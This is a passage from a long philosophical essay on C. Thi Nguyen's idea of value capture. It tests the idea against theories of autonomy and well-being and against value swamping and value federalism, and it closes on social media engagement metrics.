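Nguyen's boredom with the philosophy he wrote for the rankings shows how slow the process can be. In an interview quoted by Daily Nous, he said that he had given up the chance to be a lawyer or work in Silicon Valley, and that love was the only possible reason to choose philosophy instead. But 99% Invisible reports that he spent ten years in the profession and nearly quit before he began to follow his curiosity. His boredom was a sign that something was wrong, but if he had quit, he would have blamed philosophy for a problem that came largely from its rankings.

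Boredom is an especially poor guide for beginners. Nguyen himself cites the philosopher Talbot Brewer for the view that beginners often have trouble seeing the value of an activity and may need long immersion before they can. A child who quit the piano because scales bored her would never find out what it is like to play well. An outside standard, such as graded exams, might keep her going until she could judge for herself.

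The best reply is that practical induction doesn't have to rely on a single feeling, because a person can change one thing and see whether the feeling changes. When Nguyen changed his goal and kept climbing, the dread went away, which was fairly good evidence that the goal had caused it. The statistics student could run a similar test by sitting in on an advanced class. Critics would also need to show that people misread themselves badly enough to make a standard designed for strangers a better guide, and an institution gets hardly any information about whether a particular person is bored.

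Some goods, however, can't be judged by feel. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a man who adjusted his idea of health only by how he felt would miss it until it harmed him. He needs an outside measure, and he probably shouldn't tailor the threshold to his temperament.

### Standards that correct people

A person who tailors a value to herself learns how well it suits her, but she may learn nothing about how it affects other people. According to In-Mind, people prone to boredom found social-distancing rules harder to follow during the COVID-19 pandemic and were more likely to break them. These people were right that the rules were unpleasant for them, but the rules existed largely to protect others, whose illness would not have been reflected in their own discomfort.

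The same problem can affect groups. Imagine a hiring committee that has learned over the years to value "good colleagues". Its members enjoy working together, so they feel the standard has served them well. But they may also have been hiring people from the same few universities who share their manners and jokes. If they adjusted the standard based on how pleasant the department feels, they would only make it more exclusive. Even a crude count of publications might lead them to consider someone they would otherwise have passed over.

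Nguyen accepts that an outside standard is sometimes worth the loss of fit. In the abstract of his article's preprint, he gives reducing carbon dioxide emissions as a case where precise coordination matters more, and people's aesthetic lives as one where it doesn't. He could add that the committee can use the publication count as a check without being captured by it. This is true, but the rigidity that makes a metric a bad personal value is part of what makes it useful here. A committee free to ignore the count whenever it seems wrong will be tempted to ignore it in just the cases where it was needed.

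### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The argument depends most on the third premise. Few people would deny that values that fit are better, historians have given good reasons to think that institutional metrics resist adjustment, and the fifth premise is nearly part of the definition of capture. But if a person can't tell how her life is going, or if the effects that matter fall on somebody else, her own adjustments may not improve on a ready-made standard.

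The argument is therefore weakest for addictions, illnesses without symptoms, skills that take years of dull practice, and duties to other people. It is strongest where a person's own experience is most of what makes the activity worthwhile, as with a hobby, a friendship or a taste in music. A climber who comes home happy from an elegant route can hardly be wrong that it was a good day's climbing. The choice of a law school falls in between. An applicant can learn more from a visit than from any magazine about whether she likes the seminars and the people, but the visit can't show her how well the school will prepare her for a courtroom ten years later.

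## Whether captured values are still a person's own

Many people first object to value capture on grounds of ownership rather than fit. They feel that a devotion to step counts can't belong to the person who has it, because it came from a fitness watch. But a captured person can embrace a metric completely. The money-maker Nguyen describes has no inner conflict about his work, and we can suppose that he doesn't wish he cared less about money. If he still has everything he wants, it is hard to say which of his own values the metric has displaced.

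The objection might mean that the value is inauthentic, or not truly the person's own. It might also mean that she lacks autonomy, the capacity to govern herself. Philosophers disagree about how closely these ideas are connected. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree partly about whether anyone has a "true" self for her values to express. People who think that society forms the self understand autonomy differently, and some deny that autonomy exists.

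### Why Nguyen set the autonomy argument aside

Nguyen set aside his early claim that capture damages autonomy because he hadn't found a condition of autonomy that captured people fail and other people meet. Among the obvious candidates, requiring values to come from within would rule out everyone, while requiring only consent would let many captured people qualify. Some would even seem to gain autonomy, because a step counter or language app helps them do what they had long intended but had been too weak-willed to start.

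Feminist philosophers had already criticized the picture of a person who makes himself by his own choices. The Philosopher summarises two of their complaints. The first is that the picture credits a person's will with what his social relations did. Simone de Beauvoir argued that it is hard to imagine creating yourself while constantly cleaning up after a child, and that a man can live the life of the mind because someone else cooks his meals. The second is that the picture treats independence and detachment as morally good, when these may just be the values of men who had other people to depend on.

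Theories of relational autonomy are attempts to do without this picture. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two kinds. In causal versions, relationships help people develop autonomy and keep exercising it. In constitutive versions, a person's social environment or standing is part of what her autonomy consists in. Nguyen cannot use either kind to object to a value simply because other people supplied it. The friend who taught him to love jazz may well have made him more autonomous. On a constitutive theory, a law school dean might lack autonomy because her trustees can fire her over a ranking, but that would be true whether or not she had come to care about the ranking.

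Nguyen still addresses autonomy in a footnote about John Owens and Alan Cribb, who think that fitness trackers may help with procedural autonomy, the inner process of deciding, but can't help people act on their decisions when social inequality stands in the way. Nguyen replies that trackers also significantly undermine the inner process. But he doesn't explain how much control over her values a person needs, and nobody has complete control over what she cares about.

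Nguyen also makes the boundary between the person and the device harder to draw. Some philosophers argue that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if she relies on it in the right way. Nguyen suggests that a device can similarly become part of a person's system of values, as when she checks the device on her wrist to find out whether she had a good day. If he is right, a captured person's standard is part of her extended mind even though a company designed and still controls it.

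### Four people to test

Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a value is a person's own, or whether she is self-governing in holding it. This section applies them to the same four people.

The first case is a hypothetical money-maker who entered his profession because he enjoyed the work, but over ten years came to care only about what it pays.

The second is a woman who wants to speak Portuguese with her husband's family. She knows she gives up easily, so she picks an app, hoping its points will hook her. They do, and she now practises every night.

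The third is the Deferential Wife, a character the philosopher Thomas Hill invented in 1973. She defers to her husband's wishes and puts her own interests second. She believes serving her family is her proper role and is proud of how well she does it.

The fourth is an aspirant in Agnes Callard's sense (*Aspiration*, 2018). Classical music currently puts her to sleep, but she signs up for a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love it.

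### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt says a person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. In a passage quoted by Pomona College, he writes that a person exercises freedom of the will in bringing her will into line with her second-order volitions.

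Frankfurt compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire, and can meaningfully claim that the force moving him is "a force other than his own" (Frankfurt, quoted in Rostbøll). The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires he should act on. The willing addict is pleased to be addicted and would do whatever was necessary to get his craving back if it faded, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains. Frankfurt thinks that the willing addict's will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether or not he approved of it, but that he has made the craving his own by approving of it.

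The money-maker resembles the willing addict. If he became indifferent to money, he might hire a coach to help him want it again. By Frankfurt's test, his love of money is his own, and the wife's wish to serve is hers. The language learner passes even more clearly, since she wanted to feel the pull of the points before she felt it. Oddly, the aspirant does worst, because she wants to be moved by the music, but halfway through a symphony her stronger desire is to go home.

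The test's weakness is that a metric can shape second-order desires too. After ten years among people who admire high earners, the money-maker may have learned both to want money and to approve of wanting it. If we ask whether he wants to approve, the same question arises one level up. Greenspan explains that Frankfurt first introduced the idea of wholeheartedness to stop this regress. It can end when a person has a clear commitment and no conflict about it.

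This may help with an ambivalent smoker, but it makes the test worse at detecting capture. Nguyen avoids the word "alienation" for a similar reason. Drawing on Rahel Jaeggi, he notes that many theories of alienation describe people who are divided against themselves and can't identify with their work. Captured people may have fewer inner conflicts than the rest of us because they have fewer values left to conflict. A test that looks for inner conflict is therefore least likely to detect capture in the people it affects most completely.

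### Having a policy

Michael Bratman bases ownership on planning. He thinks people have self-governing policies, which are standing intentions about what to count as a reason in deciding what to do. A man with a bad temper may have a policy of giving no weight to his wish to get even. Bratman thinks such a policy represents the man's own standpoint because it ties his decisions together over the years, and because he is settled on it and has no conflicting policy.

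The aspirant does better by this standard. She can't yet make herself enjoy Brahms, but she can have a policy of treating his symphonies as worth her attention. The wife has a policy too, since she gives her husband's wishes decisive weight.

Bratman's idea also applies to John and Shelley, the travellers with the Fitbits. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. If they had no policy of ranking steps above an evening with a friend, and just happened to choose steps every night, then their choices didn't fully represent them. If they had agreed before the trip to put steps first, they would have been just as captured, but the policy would have been their own.

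The larger problem is that metrics make excellent policies. Nguyen himself uses Bratman's work to explain their appeal. A rule of taking the higher-paying job is much easier to follow for thirty years than a rule of taking the more interesting one. So institutional metrics are especially good at tying a person's decisions together, which, in Bratman's account, is part of what gives a policy its authority.

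Some philosophers doubt that any such procedure can settle whether a value is a person's own. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* defends the view that people act autonomously when their actions come from their substantive commitments, with care as the motive that connects the two. This view might distinguish application capture from wholesale capture. In application capture, an academic may still care about understanding but choose what to write based on citations, so her papers no longer come from what she cares about. In wholesale capture, the money-maker has changed what he cares about, so his actions fully express his commitments.

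### Looking back at how it happened

Neither Frankfurt's test nor Bratman's depends much on how a person got her values. A skilful enough brainwasher could install second-order desires or policies that satisfy both. John Christman therefore adds a condition about history. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) he asks whether the person resisted the process that gave her a desire, or would have resisted it if she had been paying attention. She must also be able to reflect on the process without impairment. In later work he asks whether she would feel alienated from a value if she looked back at how she acquired it.

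Nguyen counts both brainwashing and willing adoption as value capture, but Christman's condition would distinguish between them. The language learner easily meets the condition because she set up the process herself.

The money-maker's result depends on when he reflects on how he changed. Suppose he now looks back on the last ten years, including his first bonus, the dinners where colleagues compared salaries, and the month he stopped playing the cello. He might wince, but if money is now his only standard, he will probably approve of the process that made him rich. His younger self might have been horrified, but young people are horrified by many things they later come to like. Christman could reply that the older man's reflection is impaired, but he would first have to show that capture impairs reflection, which is part of what is in dispute.

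The history of the wife's deference is harder to judge because it probably began in childhood, before she had other values that could give her reason to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* includes excessive deference among the hard cases, where feminists disagree about whether and how autonomy is diminished.

### Being ready to answer

Andrea Westlund argues that an autonomous person holds herself answerable for the commitments she acts on. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) explains that this takes more than an ability to argue, because the person must also feel that she owes a response to a legitimate challenge. A deeply deferential wife may be able to construct arguments, but she hears every challenge to her commitments as meant for someone else and sees herself as the messenger.

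Jackson summarises an earlier example of Westlund's, in which the deferential wife talks to a friend about moving to Minneapolis. A wife like this can explain herself only with reasons that are themselves deferential, such as that her husband wants to go. A woman who always defers to her mother defers just as much, but she might explain that deferring is good for her because her mother is wise and loves her, which is a reason of her own. Westlund would count even a very subordinate wife as autonomous if she held herself answerable for choosing to be subordinate.

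Metrics can produce something like deep deference. An applicant might say that a law school is good because it is ranked seventh. If a friend asks why that makes it good for her, she might reply that the firm she wants to join recruits there. Or she might refer the friend to U.S. News, treating a question about her own choice as one for the magazine to answer. Westlund's account comes closer than the others to Nguyen's worry, because a person who feels she owes an answer is likely to review a metric and drop it if she finds no good reason to keep it.

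Westlund thinks that answerability also requires some humility, meaning that a person is open to finding out that she can't defend her commitments. James Rocha, one of her critics in Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011), *Commentaries on Catriona Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera*, argued that she must call Clayton Bigsby autonomous. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist in a Dave Chappelle sketch who doesn't know that he is Black, and he has written books defending his views. Westlund replies that he is too sure of his arguments to be answerable. Captured people may also be unusually good at giving answers, because metrics are easy to cite. But a money-maker with a confident reply to everything might fail Westlund's test, while the aspirant might pass it even if all he can say is that people he trusts hear something in Brahms.

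A person can also be answerable without anyone ever challenging her. Westlund thinks most people are in this position with some of their deepest values, and that they are no less autonomous as long as they would respond properly to a challenge. In a profession where everyone counts citations, perhaps nobody will ask a scholar why citations matter. Her autonomy then depends on how she would respond to a question she has never heard, which is hard for her or anyone else to know.

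Christman, another commentator, argues that Westlund's test concerns a person's competence at self-government rather than whether her values are her own. A woman may return to her original values after the most searching questions, and they will have been hers all along. If she couldn't have answered the questions, she lacked that competence. He adds that if the purpose of answering is to make sure she has good reasons, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions as well as a person could.

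Westlund insists that more than competence at weighing reasons is involved, but she accepts that autonomy and authenticity can come apart. *Answerability*, a chapter defending constitutive theories against her, goes further and argues that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy. Her test can therefore support the claim that some captured people have stopped governing themselves, but not that their values belong to somebody else. (A similar dispute has started over value changes caused by AI systems, where Aboodi, as *Inauthentic Value Shifts* reports, denies that inauthenticity is a problem separate from manipulation.)

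The table lists the most natural verdicts alongside Nguyen's definition of value capture. The first three tests concern whether the value is the person's own, and Westlund's concerns whether the person is autonomous.

| Person | Captured? | Frankfurt | Bratman | Christman | Westlund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-maker | Yes | Own | Own, if he has a policy and hasn't just drifted | Depends on when he looks back | Depends on whether he is open to doubt |
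| Language learner | Only if points now decide how she studies | Own | Own | Own | Autonomous, if she would answer for her use of points |
| Deferential wife | Arguable, since her husband's wishes aren't a fixed standard | Own | Own | Depends on her upbringing | Autonomous unless her deference is deep |
| Aspirant | No | Not yet her own | Own | Own | Autonomous |

None of the tests gives the same results as the second column. The mismatch is clearest with Frankfurt's test, which the money-maker passes despite being captured and the aspirant fails despite not being captured.

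### Borrowing a value in order to grow into it

Callard's account of the aspirant explains this mismatch better. The aspirant acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons. She goes to class partly for reasons she can already appreciate, such as liking the teacher, and partly for a value she knows she doesn't yet grasp well. Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which people pursue a kind of success, such as wealth or fame, whose value they think they already understand.

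Suppose the aspirant gets an A in her music course but still hears only noise. She knows she hasn't got what she came for, while a classmate captured by grades has got what he wanted and has no reason to keep listening. Both took a standard from somebody else, but the aspirant expects to find more in the music than she can now describe.

Nguyen's jazz example is close to what Callard calls aspiration, although he notes that she requires the process to start from a desire to become the kind of person who has the value. Someone whose friend drags her to a concert might come to love jazz without having wanted to be a jazz lover. Nguyen can allow this, because he cares more about whether she later develops the value in her own way.

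But a value can be a person's own without any expectation of learning more. A father may be certain that his daughter matters to him and have no plan to revise this, and nobody would call him captured. The money-maker could claim that his love of money is equally settled. One can reply that the father still has a lot to learn about what is good for his daughter, while the money-maker only has to read a number. That is a good reason to think the father's value is richer, but it doesn't show that the money-maker's value is any less his own. The complaint therefore has to rest on whether the money-maker is worse off.

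### A pill for loving step counts

The woman described earlier has her best week, by her own standards, when she spends 2 hours walking and 8 climbing with friends. If she took a pill that made her love step counts and forget why she cared about anything else, she would walk for all 10 hours the next week and be delighted. Whether the pill would have harmed her depends on what makes a life go well.

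On a present-desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she now wants. Before the pill she had the best week available by her own standards, and after it she takes as many steps as she can. Both times she gets as much of what she wants as possible, so on this theory she loses nothing. If she wants steps more than she ever wanted to climb, a theory that gives more weight to stronger desires may even count the pill as an improvement.

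Derek Parfit raised a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines someone who offers to addict you to a drug that gives you no pleasure and to supply it for life, so that every morning you will have a strong desire and be able to satisfy it. On a theory that adds up satisfied desires, you should accept. Parfit suggests counting only desires about how your life goes as a whole. Most people wouldn't want to live as addicts, so they should refuse. This solves the drug case but not the pill case, because the pill also changes what the woman who takes it wants from her life as a whole.

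A defender of present desires could say that the climber's desires before the pill count against taking it. On Sunday she wants to keep climbing, so she has reason to refuse. But if she takes it anyway, on this view she has no reason to regret it by Monday. To say on Monday that she is worse off, the defender would have to let her past desires overrule her present ones. By the same reasoning, a woman who wanted to be a pirate when she was seven is worse off for not having become one. Appealing to past desires also doesn't work for the prospective law student who finds a ranking before she has worked out what she wants.

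Idealised-desire theories define a person's good as what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly. In Peter Railton's version, it is what that better-informed self would want for her as she actually is. Such a theory can explain what the woman in the pill case has lost by her own standard, without anyone telling her what ought to matter. She has forgotten what climbing was like, and if she could vividly remember an evening at the wall with her friends, she would probably want it back.

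John Stuart Mill thought that to compare two pleasures we should ask people who know both. The woman knew both walking and climbing before the pill, but afterwards she remembers only the appeal of steps, so her earlier judgment deserves more trust. The aspirant's later judgment deserves more trust, because she will know more about music after the class than before it. This difference in knowledge explains why the first change looks like a loss and the second like growth, even though both people end up wanting something new.

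The result depends on the person's psychology, which is a drawback of the idealised-desire theory. If a stronger pill removed only her capacity to care, she could remember every climb in detail and still prefer steps, and the theorist would have to accept that steps are best for her. John Rawls accepted a similar conclusion in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) about an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Critics such as David Sobel and Connie Rosati also doubt that one person could properly appreciate every life she might lead. Someone who had fully experienced both a life devoted to steps and a life without them might be so changed that her preferences would be weak evidence of what was good for the woman who took the pill.

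On an objective theory, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants them. By this standard, the woman is worse off because she used to spend 8 hours a week with her friends and now spends none, and a stronger pill would not change that. The money-maker is also worse off if he has lost his friends and his cello, however cheerful he is.

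Anyone who takes this view has to defend the list. Railton objects that a person's good would be intolerably alien to her if it couldn't engage her even when she was rational and fully aware, and the money-maker might well say the same. Nguyen faces a further difficulty, because a list of goods with fixed weights, applied to everyone, would be the kind of off-the-rack standard he warns against. He would need a list general enough to leave the details to each person, one that included friendship but not how many evenings a week to spend with friends. That list could show that the woman had lost something when she gave up her friends. It would be less useful for a climber who keeps her friends and her health but chases difficulty ratings when elegant routes would have suited her better.

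Nguyen tries to avoid choosing a theory of well-being by appealing to the simpler aim of an interested and engaged life. That aim can't explain what the woman in the pill example has lost, because someone fascinated by her step count is interested and engaged. To say that she has lost something, he would need either an idealised-desire theory or an objective one. An idealised-desire theory fits his respect for individual differences better, but he would then have to accept that some thoroughly captured people have lost nothing.

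Such people may be rare, since real metrics don't work like pills. John and Shelley presumably still remembered why they used to enjoy a long dinner, and their friend was there to remind them. If they had gone to the opera one night and wished they had gone all week, that would show they had lost something, by standards they still held, in following the step count. If they had sat through it thinking about their steps, that would be weaker evidence the other way, because one evening might not be enough to revive an interest they had neglected for years.

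## Values set by large groups, and how far they should reach

John and Shelley had no say in how a Fitbit counts. But people can also end up with narrow values that they helped to write, which Nguyen calls value swamping. It happens when:

1. An agent has rich and subtle values, or is developing them.
2. The agent takes part in a large-scale social process that produces a specification of shared values.
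3. That specification comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in the relevant domain.

Nguyen says that only the second condition differs from value capture. A captured person finds the explicit value ready-made, whereas a swamped person had a hand in making it. (His third condition also leaves out the words "in unmodified form", but he doesn't discuss the change.)

### The campaign for more posts

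Nguyen's example is a slightly fictionalized story from his own university. The humanities departments united because the science departments and the business school kept cutting into their budgets. After a long discussion of realistic goals, they agreed to push for a fast 5% increase in the number of humanities posts and to try, over a longer period, to raise the representation of people of colour in the faculty by 20%.

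Nguyen would have loved to campaign also for new hires with creative work and more varied intellectual interests. Every department may have cared about creativity, but the campaign needed a few specific demands to take to senior administrators, and a changing group of faculty representatives had to be able to track progress for years. If the humanities had 200 posts, anyone could check for 10 more by counting names, but someone would have to read the new hires' work to judge its creativity, and a historian and a musicologist would look for different things in it.

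The departments chose these targets themselves and approved of the result, so Nguyen doesn't think we can say that the values weren't their own. He also thinks that swamping leaves more room for tailoring than capture does, because a group can draw on its own experience when it sets a target. Creativity dropped out because a large group had to act together over a long time.

As Nguyen tells it, the story illustrates the second condition better than the third. He still wants creative colleagues, so the targets haven't come to dominate his own thinking. They would have if, years later, he and the other professors judged the health of the humanities by the number of posts and counted ten dull appointments as a triumph.

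### Outside origin and scale

Values can therefore fit badly because they come from outside or because they have to work for many different people. The earlier example of three climbers who share a weight for difficulty separates these reasons. If the climbers choose the weight themselves, they can replace the convenient 8 with 5, the average of the weights that suit them best, and cut their average loss from 15 to 6. But no shared weight, however fairly chosen, can bring their average loss below 6.

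Most of the cases so far involve both problems. A law school applicant has no say in the U.S. News formula, and the magazine applies the same formula to every school. Deans have some influence because they fill in surveys that affect the ranking, but they don't decide how much the surveys count.

The wife who defers to her husband has a problem because her standard comes from someone else, but it doesn't come from a large group. Her husband alone sets it, and he could adapt it to her if he cared to. Climbing grades are closer to swamping, since climbers agree on them among themselves. Nguyen could have disputed the grade of a particular route, but this would hardly have helped him when chasing grades made him miserable.

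The remedies differ too. Giving applicants a vote on the law school formula would address the problem of outsiders setting it, but future tax lawyers and immigration activists would still have to use the same list.

### Does democratic deliberation lose what people know?

Nguyen draws on Hélène Landemore's defence of democracy in his argument for tailoring, but he thinks she is too hopeful about large groups. In *Democratic Reason*, Landemore (2009) argues that a large group will usually decide better than a few of its most able members because it has more cognitive diversity, meaning more ways of seeing a problem. She relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem-solvers does better than a group of the best individuals. For example, the problem must be hard, and everyone must be reasonably able.

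She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which all but one of the jurors are at first convinced that the defendant is guilty. A juror who grew up in the slums points out that people don't use a switchblade the way the prosecution's story requires. Then someone asks about the red marks on a witness's nose, and the jurors realise that she normally wears glasses and probably couldn't see the crime. None of them would have reached the right verdict alone.

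Landemore thinks democratic deliberation pools knowledge in the same way. Majority voting then helps to cancel out people's errors, provided they judge by different things. The published version of her paper, *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (Landemore 2012), supports reforms that would give citizens a larger role in decisions.

In a footnote, Nguyen objects that Landemore ignores the problem of scale and assumes that deliberation preserves what the participants know. He thinks Scott's work on legibility shows that collecting information at scale always loses much of it, and he concludes that she undervalues local government.

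His claim that Landemore ignores scale is too strong, at least for the 2009 paper. She acknowledges there that deliberation becomes chaotic in a very large group, and proposes leaving it to representatives. She would ideally choose them by lot, because she expects a random sample to preserve more cognitive diversity than an election would, though she concedes this may not be feasible.

This answers a worry about how many people can talk to one another, but Nguyen also worries about what they can write down at the end. The jurors only have to agree on "guilty" or "not guilty" for one defendant, so they don't need to explain in their verdict how people use switchblades. A national assembly that decided what universities should value would have to write a standard that strangers could apply to chemists and poets for years. The humanities professors could have understood one another's ideas of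 creativity perfectly and still left creativity off their list.

Landemore also assumes that there is a right answer, as there is about whether the defendant committed the murder. But the right answer about what to aim for in climbing may differ from climber to climber. A large group may therefore be better than an individual at working out which policy would reduce pollution, but worse at specifying what makes a piece of music worth hearing.

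Her theory even partly supports Nguyen's worry about metrics, because she accepts that majority voting magnifies any mistakes voters share. If everyone on a hiring board judges candidates by citations, they will tend to overlook the same people, and adding members who judge the same way won't help.

Nguyen qualifies his claim by saying the loss is inevitable for "beings like us, using the methodologies we are presently using". This leaves open whether new methods, perhaps including language models, could preserve more detail. But he also says the tension between small and large scales cannot be eliminated, because people understand their own surroundings much better than distant ones. Both claims can be true if better methods reduce the loss without ending it. Even if the centre knew everything about everyone, people who differ would still be living by one standard.

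### Value federalism

Nguyen proposes value federalism. In a federal country, the nation makes some laws, while states, counties and cities make others. He thinks people should likewise set some values at the largest scale, some in smaller communities and some for themselves. Someone who joins a large project can accept its blunt targets for her work there without using them to guide the rest of her life.

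The climbing example can show when a middle level helps. Suppose two clubs have three climbers each. The members' best weights are 1, 2 and 3 in one club, and 7, 8 and 9 in the other. As before, each climber's loss is the squared difference between the weight she uses and her best one.

| How the climbers set the weight | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Both clubs use 5 | 9.67 |
| Each club uses its own average, 2 or 8 | 0.67 |
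| Each climber sets her own and misses by 1 | 1 |

If the clubs can find their averages, they do slightly better than climbers who misjudge themselves by 1, and far better than a common standard. But this is because the members of each club are so alike. If one club's best weights were 1, 3 and 8 and the other's were 2, 7 and 9, separate club standards would leave an average loss of 8.67, barely better than a single weight for everybody.

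Sharing a standard can also bring benefits that the table omits. The climbers in the table lose an average of 9 points each when one weight replaces the two club weights. The change would be worth making only if they gained more than that from, say, a guidebook that both clubs could use.

Nguyen's clearest case for a large-scale value is reducing carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, so local knowledge helps little in deciding what to count. One country's cuts also achieve little if others don't follow. Local knowledge matters more in deciding how to cut emissions, since a city can close streets to cars more easily than a farming district with no buses can.

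He puts vaccination in the same group. The case for a shared target is strong because one person's immunity helps to protect others, and a health service needs to know how many people are immune. But people's medical needs vary more than tonnes of carbon dioxide do. A vaccine that is safe for almost everyone may be dangerous for someone with a severe allergy, so a programme also needs doctors who can make exceptions.

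Nguyen finds it much harder to see what people would gain from all pursuing the same specification of fitness or musical value. A woman who likes lifting heavy weights doesn't get less out of it because her neighbour prefers trail running. Still, parts of these domains need shared standards. A fire brigade may want every recruit to be able to carry an adult down a ladder, and an orchestra's players have to tune to the same note, although their audience can love the symphony for different reasons. So value federalism works better if people choose a scale for each question instead of for a whole domain.

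### Who chooses the scale?

A federal country has a constitution and courts to settle which level of government makes a decision. Nguyen doesn't say who would settle which level sets a value. If the whole society did, the process would be subject to the same pressures that cause swamping, and some goals might seem to belong at the top just because officials can easily count them. If each person decided for herself, someone could declare her carbon emissions a private matter.

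Nguyen's test is to weigh the benefits of coordination against the loss of fit, but people will disagree about both. Many parents want a school to suit their own child, while civil rights groups have defended standardized tests because they reveal unequal outcomes across a country. The test works best where one person's choices clearly harm others, as with carbon emissions, or clearly don't, as with taste in music. It gives much less guidance about schools. Nguyen could reply that federalism isn't useless just because federal countries constantly argue about who should decide what.

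Communities much smaller than a nation can also impose values on their members. Sanders, in *The Magpie 4*, quotes Nguyen's account in *The Score* of the lists that rank philosophy departments and journals. Small groups of philosophers compile these lists from annual surveys. The lists have no official authority, but Nguyen says that most professional philosophers follow them closely and know exactly where they stand. The rankings made Nguyen himself miserable.

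A local standard may also protect prejudice. In the interview with Mounk, Nguyen says that even the strongest critics of quantification will usually admit that a deeply sexist institution sometimes needs a blunt number. Its members may not believe there is a problem until someone shows them that only 5% of their employees are women and that women do just as well on standardized measures. The same kind of number can damage a group whose standards are subtle but sound, and outsiders often can't tell which kind of group they are looking at. For a long time Nguyen thought hard bop, a style of jazz, was random fast noise and that its fans were only pretending to like it, but he eventually came to hear what they heard.

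This is a reason to let each level check the others. A university could let departments decide what good philosophy is while publishing how many women each one hires. Each department would have to explain its figure, though the figure alone wouldn't settle whether the department was biased.

### Keeping a metric under control

People can protect themselves from capture and swamping by deciding in advance when they will review a metric. Nguyen tells Mounk that it is very good for some runners to chase a number for a while, as long as they later ask whether it is still the right target. Mounk describes a successful but unhappy student who put a reminder on her phone's background to ask herself whether this was the game she wanted to be playing.

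A review of a metric needs to use something other than that metric. The board game journalist Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, recalls a period when he rushed through the easiest lessons on Duolingo just before midnight to keep up his streak of consecutive days. Judged by his streak, he was doing well, but he could see that he was learning very little.

Institutions can ask what would happen to a metric if they fully achieved their purpose. Martin repeats an example from *The Score*: the U.S. State Department rates countries' efforts against sex trafficking by how many traffickers they convict. Nguyen points out that trafficking tends to disappear when poverty falls. A country that ended trafficking by reducing poverty would have no traffickers left to convict, so it would get a bad rating.

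The evidence for scheduled reviews is mostly anecdotal. Using several metrics has somewhat better support, from the accounting experiments on managers' pay and the interviews at business schools. Several metrics help only if they stay separate, though. U.S. News counted twelve things about each law school, but applicants mostly saw a single rank.

A third precaution is to use a metric only for the job it was introduced to do. The humanities departments could use their 5% target when negotiating with administrators and ignore it when hiring. Hiring committees could then read candidates' work and look for creativity, which the campaign had no way to count. The way admissions committees handle the code in recommendation letters is modest evidence that this can work.

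Henderson, in *Value capture is monocropping for the soul*, gives a reason to doubt that people can do this reliably. Nguyen thinks that games keep their goals apart from the rest of life, but Henderson remembers a game of Cards Against Humanity in which he played a card about dead parents in front of a friend whose mother had just died. The card fit the rules and spirit of the game, but it still hurt his friend. If that boundary can fail during one evening among friends, it may well fail for something like a credit score, which is always in effect. The story bears on value capture only indirectly, because it involves hurt feelings rather than a score that changed someone's values.

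Nguyen's favourite example is also in dispute. According to Martin, *The Score* ends by praising BoardGameGeek, a website where people rate and review board games, as the best use of rankings Nguyen has seen. The site combines the ratings into one score for each game, but Nguyen's sense is that most serious users don't give the overall ranking much weight. Martin strongly disagrees. He cites the many notes users have sent him and the fact that publishers advertise their games' ranks, though neither he nor Nguyen offers a survey.

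Near the end of the book, Nguyen asks whether people can stop playing somebody else's game. "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here," he writes. According to 99% Invisible, his own escape from the philosophy rankings looked like career suicide at the time.

He does tell Mounk that people usually have more freedom than they realise, even when they can't avoid a metric. They may be able to change how they do their work, which work they take on, or how much they care about the score. But this freedom has limits. Martin thinks school grades are useless, but his son is in high school, and the colleges his son might apply to will still look at his grade point average.

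## Likes, followers and feeds ranked for engagement

Many people care how many strangers like their photographs, even though they don't have to, whereas a student can't opt out of her grade point average. Social media companies have built their products partly around that concern. The industry uses "engagement" to mean measured user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Platforms show some of these figures to users as scores, and use them to decide which posts people see.

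Engagement figures could capture the people who post, the people who read, or the companies that run the platforms. Posters see their likes and followers and may come to judge what they say by those numbers. Managers see engagement for the whole platform and may come to judge their product by it. Readers fit Nguyen's definition less easily, because capture requires someone to adopt an explicit expression of a value, and readers rarely see how a company scores their time on the platform.

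### Scrolling against one's own judgement

Suppose a woman means to look at her phone for ten minutes, scrolls until one in the morning, and goes to bed annoyed with herself. Her behaviour was compulsive, but her values haven't been captured, because she still judges the evening by her own standard.

A visible score can have the same effect. In his essay on Twitter, Nguyen describes how Disney ranked its hospitality workers by speed on leaderboards. Productivity and injuries both rose. The workers called the system the "electronic whip" and said they couldn't help being motivated by it even though they detested it. They worked faster because of the score, but they hadn't come to think that a fast shift was a good one.

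The distinction affects which remedies could work. The woman who scrolls too late may welcome a time limit, but someone who has come to measure her social life in followers will probably switch it off.

### What likes leave out

Nguyen starts by noting that people want different things from conversation. Some want to inform or persuade, others want friendship, and others want to work something out together. Twitter (now X) scores all of these conversations by likes, retweets and followers. Its defenders could reply that the counts reflect this variety, since each user clicks "like" for her own reasons and the total combines those reasons. Nguyen gives three answers to this objection.

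Likes favour posts that please people immediately. A reader may find weeks later that a difficult post has changed her mind, but she is unlikely to go back and like it. Posts that say what readers already believe don't lose likes to this delay.

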